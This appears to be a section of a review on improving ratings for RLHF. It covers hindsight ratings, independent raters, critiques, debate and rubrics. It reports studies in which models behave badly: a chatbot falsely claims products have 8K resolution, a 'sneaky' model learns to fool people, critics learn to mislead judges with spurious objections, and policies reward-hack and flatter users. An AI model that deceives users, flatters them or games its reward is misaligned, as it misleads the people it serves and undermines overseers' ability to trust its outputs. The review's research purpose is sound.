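### Better conditions and better raters

Raters can miss a mistake in an answer, or they can like a feature of the answer for its own sake. Most changes to the rating process address one of these errors better than the other.

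| Change | Helps raters notice mistakes? | Counters a liking for a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Yes, if they know what to check | No |
| Source documents and fact-checking tools | Yes, if they use them | No |
| Expert raters | Yes, in their own field | Only if experts don't share the taste |
| Majority votes | Only mistakes that most raters notice | Only tastes that most raters lack |
| Separate scores for correctness and style | Somewhat, by directing attention to facts | Yes, if raters can keep the scores apart |
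| Rating after the outcome is known | Yes, if the outcome reveals the mistake | Not directly |

None of the training experiments described earlier varied only the raters' time. More time would probably have helped the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who used all the time they had, but it would have helped the programmers only if they had written harder tests.

Giving raters access to sources has a similar limit, since Hosking and colleagues' crowd-workers judged facts unreliably even when told to check them online. Letting people search in a repeat of Sharma and colleagues' comparison of corrections and false answers would show how often people chose the false answer only because they couldn't check it.

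Training raters is an alternative to hiring experts. The work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, who supervised their raters closely, is a good sign that training raters can improve a policy, although they did not test supervision separately from their other choices.

Scoring correctness and style separately lets the developer decide how much style should count. Suppose a rater would give a wrong, confident answer 0.2 for correctness and 0.9 for style, and a correct, hedged answer 0.8 and 0.5. If the rater's overall preference gives style 70% of the weight, the wrong answer wins by 0.69 to 0.59. If the developer collects both scores and gives style only 30%, the correct answer wins by 0.71 to 0.41. But this works only if the correctness score is accurate, and an assertive tone can hide mistakes from raters.

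Majority votes remove mistakes that raters make independently. If each of seven raters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 71% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, because the wrong answer is persuasive, the majority is right only 29% of the time. Raters who work under the same conditions may also be less independent than they seem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey research:

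effective number of raters = N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where N is the number of raters, n the size of each group that shares working conditions, and ρ the correlation between judgments within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 48. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

### Ratings given after the outcome

*RLHS* tested the last change in the table by training policies on the resulting labels. In its main setting, a chatbot advised a shopper about three products whose features only the chatbot could see. During training, another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and chose the better of two conversations. It chose immediately after the conversations for ordinary RLHF, but for hindsight training it first learned how its purchase had turned out, for example whether the product met its requirement.

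The simulated outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had said about the product, so the chatbot could not earn a better rating by making false promises. In one example, the policy trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The policy trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained on a different kind of label. They scored the actual benefit as −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with cheaper choices scoring higher.

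| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both versions at first, so their immediate approval would not have shown which was better. Their satisfaction later fell, which suggests that they had missed something rather than simply liked the chatbot's manner.

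This trial shows that better judgments can improve a policy. However, a language model produced the training labels, and people tested only the finished policies, so the trial doesn't show how much hindsight would improve labels from human raters.

### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Another possible change is to have someone other than the user rate the answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The main reason is that a person who states a false belief in a prompt usually holds it, and so is likely to think an answer is correct if it confirms that belief.

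Suppose raters who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, while other raters choose that answer 20% of the time. If the person who stated the belief rates the answers, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If someone else rates them, it wins 26% when one person in ten holds the belief and 56% when six in ten do. Independent rating would therefore help most with unusual beliefs. It would do little about raters who don't share the belief but choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder.

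No one appears to have published a direct test of the conjecture. The nearest evidence comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization*, in which Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of preference labels. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. They then took the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one and subtracted the percentage in which it agreed less. The result was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's hh-rlhf data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

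The conjecture predicts a large difference in Chatbot Arena, where users rate answers to their own prompts. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference there was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. But hh-rlhf had the largest difference overall, and the datasets differ in their questions, answers and instructions to raters. A proper test would randomly assign each pair of answers to be rated either by the person who wrote the prompt or by someone else, then train a reward model on each set of labels and compare the resulting policies.

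### Critiques, debate and checkable answers

Raters may need help with answers they could not check even with plenty of time. One form of help is a critique, in which a language model points out possible flaws in an answer before a person judges it. Saunders and others (2022) and McAleese and others (2024) found that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, according to the review of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The models also sometimes invented flaws. Saunders and others found that larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticize.

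In debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope each debater will expose the other's false claims. They usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and has no opponent to correct it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier study with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

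Khan and others (2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and others (2024) found smaller and less consistent benefits when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Part of debate's early success therefore seems to have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, which is a different skill from finding a mistake in an answer that everyone can read.

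A third approach is to train a model to write answers that a weaker verifier can check. Kirchner and colleagues, whose "sneaky" model learned to fool people, also trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that their small verifier would accept. Elasky and colleagues point out that this method is meant to make reasoning easier to follow, while debate is meant to produce true conclusions. The method also requires problems with known answers, at least to train the verifier.

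### A debate trial with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 10 scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They recruited 507 people for five experiments. In each, about half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

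In the basic experiment, each judge first chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy limited an existing market, and the false one was that it dealt with exploratory research. Someone who believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed would tend to choose the false statement.

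The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Both wrote at the same time, so neither could answer the other within a round. After the debate, the judge chose again. In the consultancy experiment, one copy defended a single statement and the judge could ask it questions.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
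|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement under debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it overstates debate's effectiveness. The judges began almost nine points below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by that much. Their final accuracy was only 7.6 points above guessing and about nine points above consultancy. The result is therefore stronger evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it leads people to the truth.

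Carro and colleagues also combined the judgments of several people. Before the debate, majority votes were right 43.1% of the time, so voting alone did not overcome the false beliefs. After the debate, they were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by the judges' confidence. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

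Judgments made with more confidence after the debate were more often correct. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. A developer could therefore reduce rater error by discarding uncertain labels. However, those labels would probably come from the hardest questions, so the reward model would have to generalize to hard questions from easier ones, which could increase its error.

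### When help misleads the judge

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges, with mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges were mostly right to begin with, so there were more chances for a persuasive wrong argument to mislead them than there were with the human judges.

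Discussion among model judges could also favour mistakes. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Similar judges may share the same weaknesses, so adding more of them provides less protection than would be expected from their number.

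Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps, using five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model wrote an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic could argue for the position it assessed as correct, whereas a debater is assigned a side. In the consultancy baseline, the stronger model defended its answer without a critic.

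In three of the five pairs, the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. Countering persuasive wrong answers requires this kind of improvement, because each one a judge accepts would reward the policy for a mistake.

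In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference and was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked answers much less often when a critic was present, and took its objections on trust instead of verifying them. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues cannot be sure that these two conditions generally determine whether a critic helps. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

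### Training a policy with debate

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show what happens once a policy is trained to get the judge's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with mathematics questions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is like RLHF, except that an AI model supplies the judgments. Their policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

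In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. With debate, the same policy also played a critic who tried to show that the solution was wrong, and the judge read the solution and the critique before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the reward was 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

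Without the critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, as in the experiments on overoptimization. With the critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the steadier accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

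In early runs without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every question, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think critics would probably learn to mislead the judge by default. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), in which the policy became more accurate while the critic learned to convince the judge with spurious objections.

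The judge in this experiment supplied the reward directly, without a reward model. So if we treat the judge as the rater, the gap R_train − R_human was zero, and the critic helped by reducing R_human − R*. But no human judged the answers, so the experiment does not show whether the remaining mistakes would convince people.

### Rubrics and written principles

A developer can also replace an overall preference with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge scores separately. The reward is then a weighted sum:

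r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where each s is an answer's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. This extends the idea of separate scores for correctness and style. It also lets the developer see what the reward favours.

Gaebler and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria, of which they used 89. Three smaller models then used the principles to rank candidate answers, and scored the same answers on the criteria. The researchers fitted the criteria's weights to each model's rankings.

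The principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma 3's rankings was positive. It was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. Written principles therefore don't guarantee that a model's preferences will follow them. Models produced these labels, so human liking for agreement cannot be the direct cause of the positive weight. The weight is also an imperfect measure of Gemma 3's preference, because it can reflect other qualities that tend to accompany agreement.

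The rubric made the problem easy to reduce. The researchers added a penalty for sycophancy and fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. They then asked the models to rate the same text twice, once after a user said they liked it and once after a user said they disliked it. The difference between the two ratings shrank in all three models, even for arguments, which the training had not included. It didn't disappear, partly because the scores for sycophancy were imprecise.

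A rubric can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that might lead an automated judge to reward sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value without any mention of sycophancy. Its rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They trained a small Llama model against each rubric and against a second rubric that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 values. Randomly chosen values had mixed effects, so the result shows that a badly worded rubric can increase sycophancy but doesn't establish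 how often rubrics do so.

Careful wording cannot cover everything. Training may still exploit a quality the rubric omits, as it may after other repairs that remove one bias.

### Getting better judgments into the policy

The trials differ in who made the improved judgments and whether a policy learned from them.

| Trial | Source of the improved judgments | Policy trained on them? | What the trial measured |
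|---|---|---|---|
| *RLHS* | A model that knew the outcome | Yes | Benefit to human shoppers |
| Carro and colleagues | People and models who read a debate | No | Judges' accuracy |
| Elasky and colleagues | Models assisted by a critic | No | Judges' accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues | A model assisted by a critic | Yes | Correctness of the policy's answers |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Models using a rubric | Yes | Influence of the user's opinion |

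None of these trials trained a policy on judgments from assisted raters. Such judgments may improve the policy less than they improve the labels, because a reward model usually doesn't receive the critique, search results or outcome that changed the rater's mind. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment similarly lacked the passages.

Suppose each labelled pair contains one answer with a quotation and one without. In 80% of pairs the quotation is genuine and the answer containing it is correct, while in the other 20% the quotation is invented and that answer is wrong. Unaided raters choose the answer with the quotation 95% of the time. Raters with a tool that checks quotations choose it when the quotation is genuine and choose the other answer when it is invented, so all their labels are correct.

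A reward model that cannot check quotations will learn only how often raters prefer the answer with a quotation. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it gives quotations a bonus of 2.9 points when trained on the unaided raters' labels and 1.4 points when trained on the assisted raters' labels. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training then multiplies the odds of an answer with a quotation by 19 in the first case and by 4 in the second. The better labels weaken the incentive to invent quotations but don't remove it.

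The developer could collect new labels on the policy's answers. Once 80% of the policy's quotations are invented, assisted raters will reject most of them, and the reward model's bonus for quotations will become a penalty of 1.4 points. Unaided raters would keep approving them, so new labels correct this error only if raters can check the quotations. Even then, a reward model that can't check them will penalize genuine quotations too.

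A more direct solution is to give the reward model the same help as the raters. Kenton and colleagues' judge, for example, read a critique of every solution it scored. But this requires a model to stand in for people during training, and a critic trained against that model may learn to mislead it.
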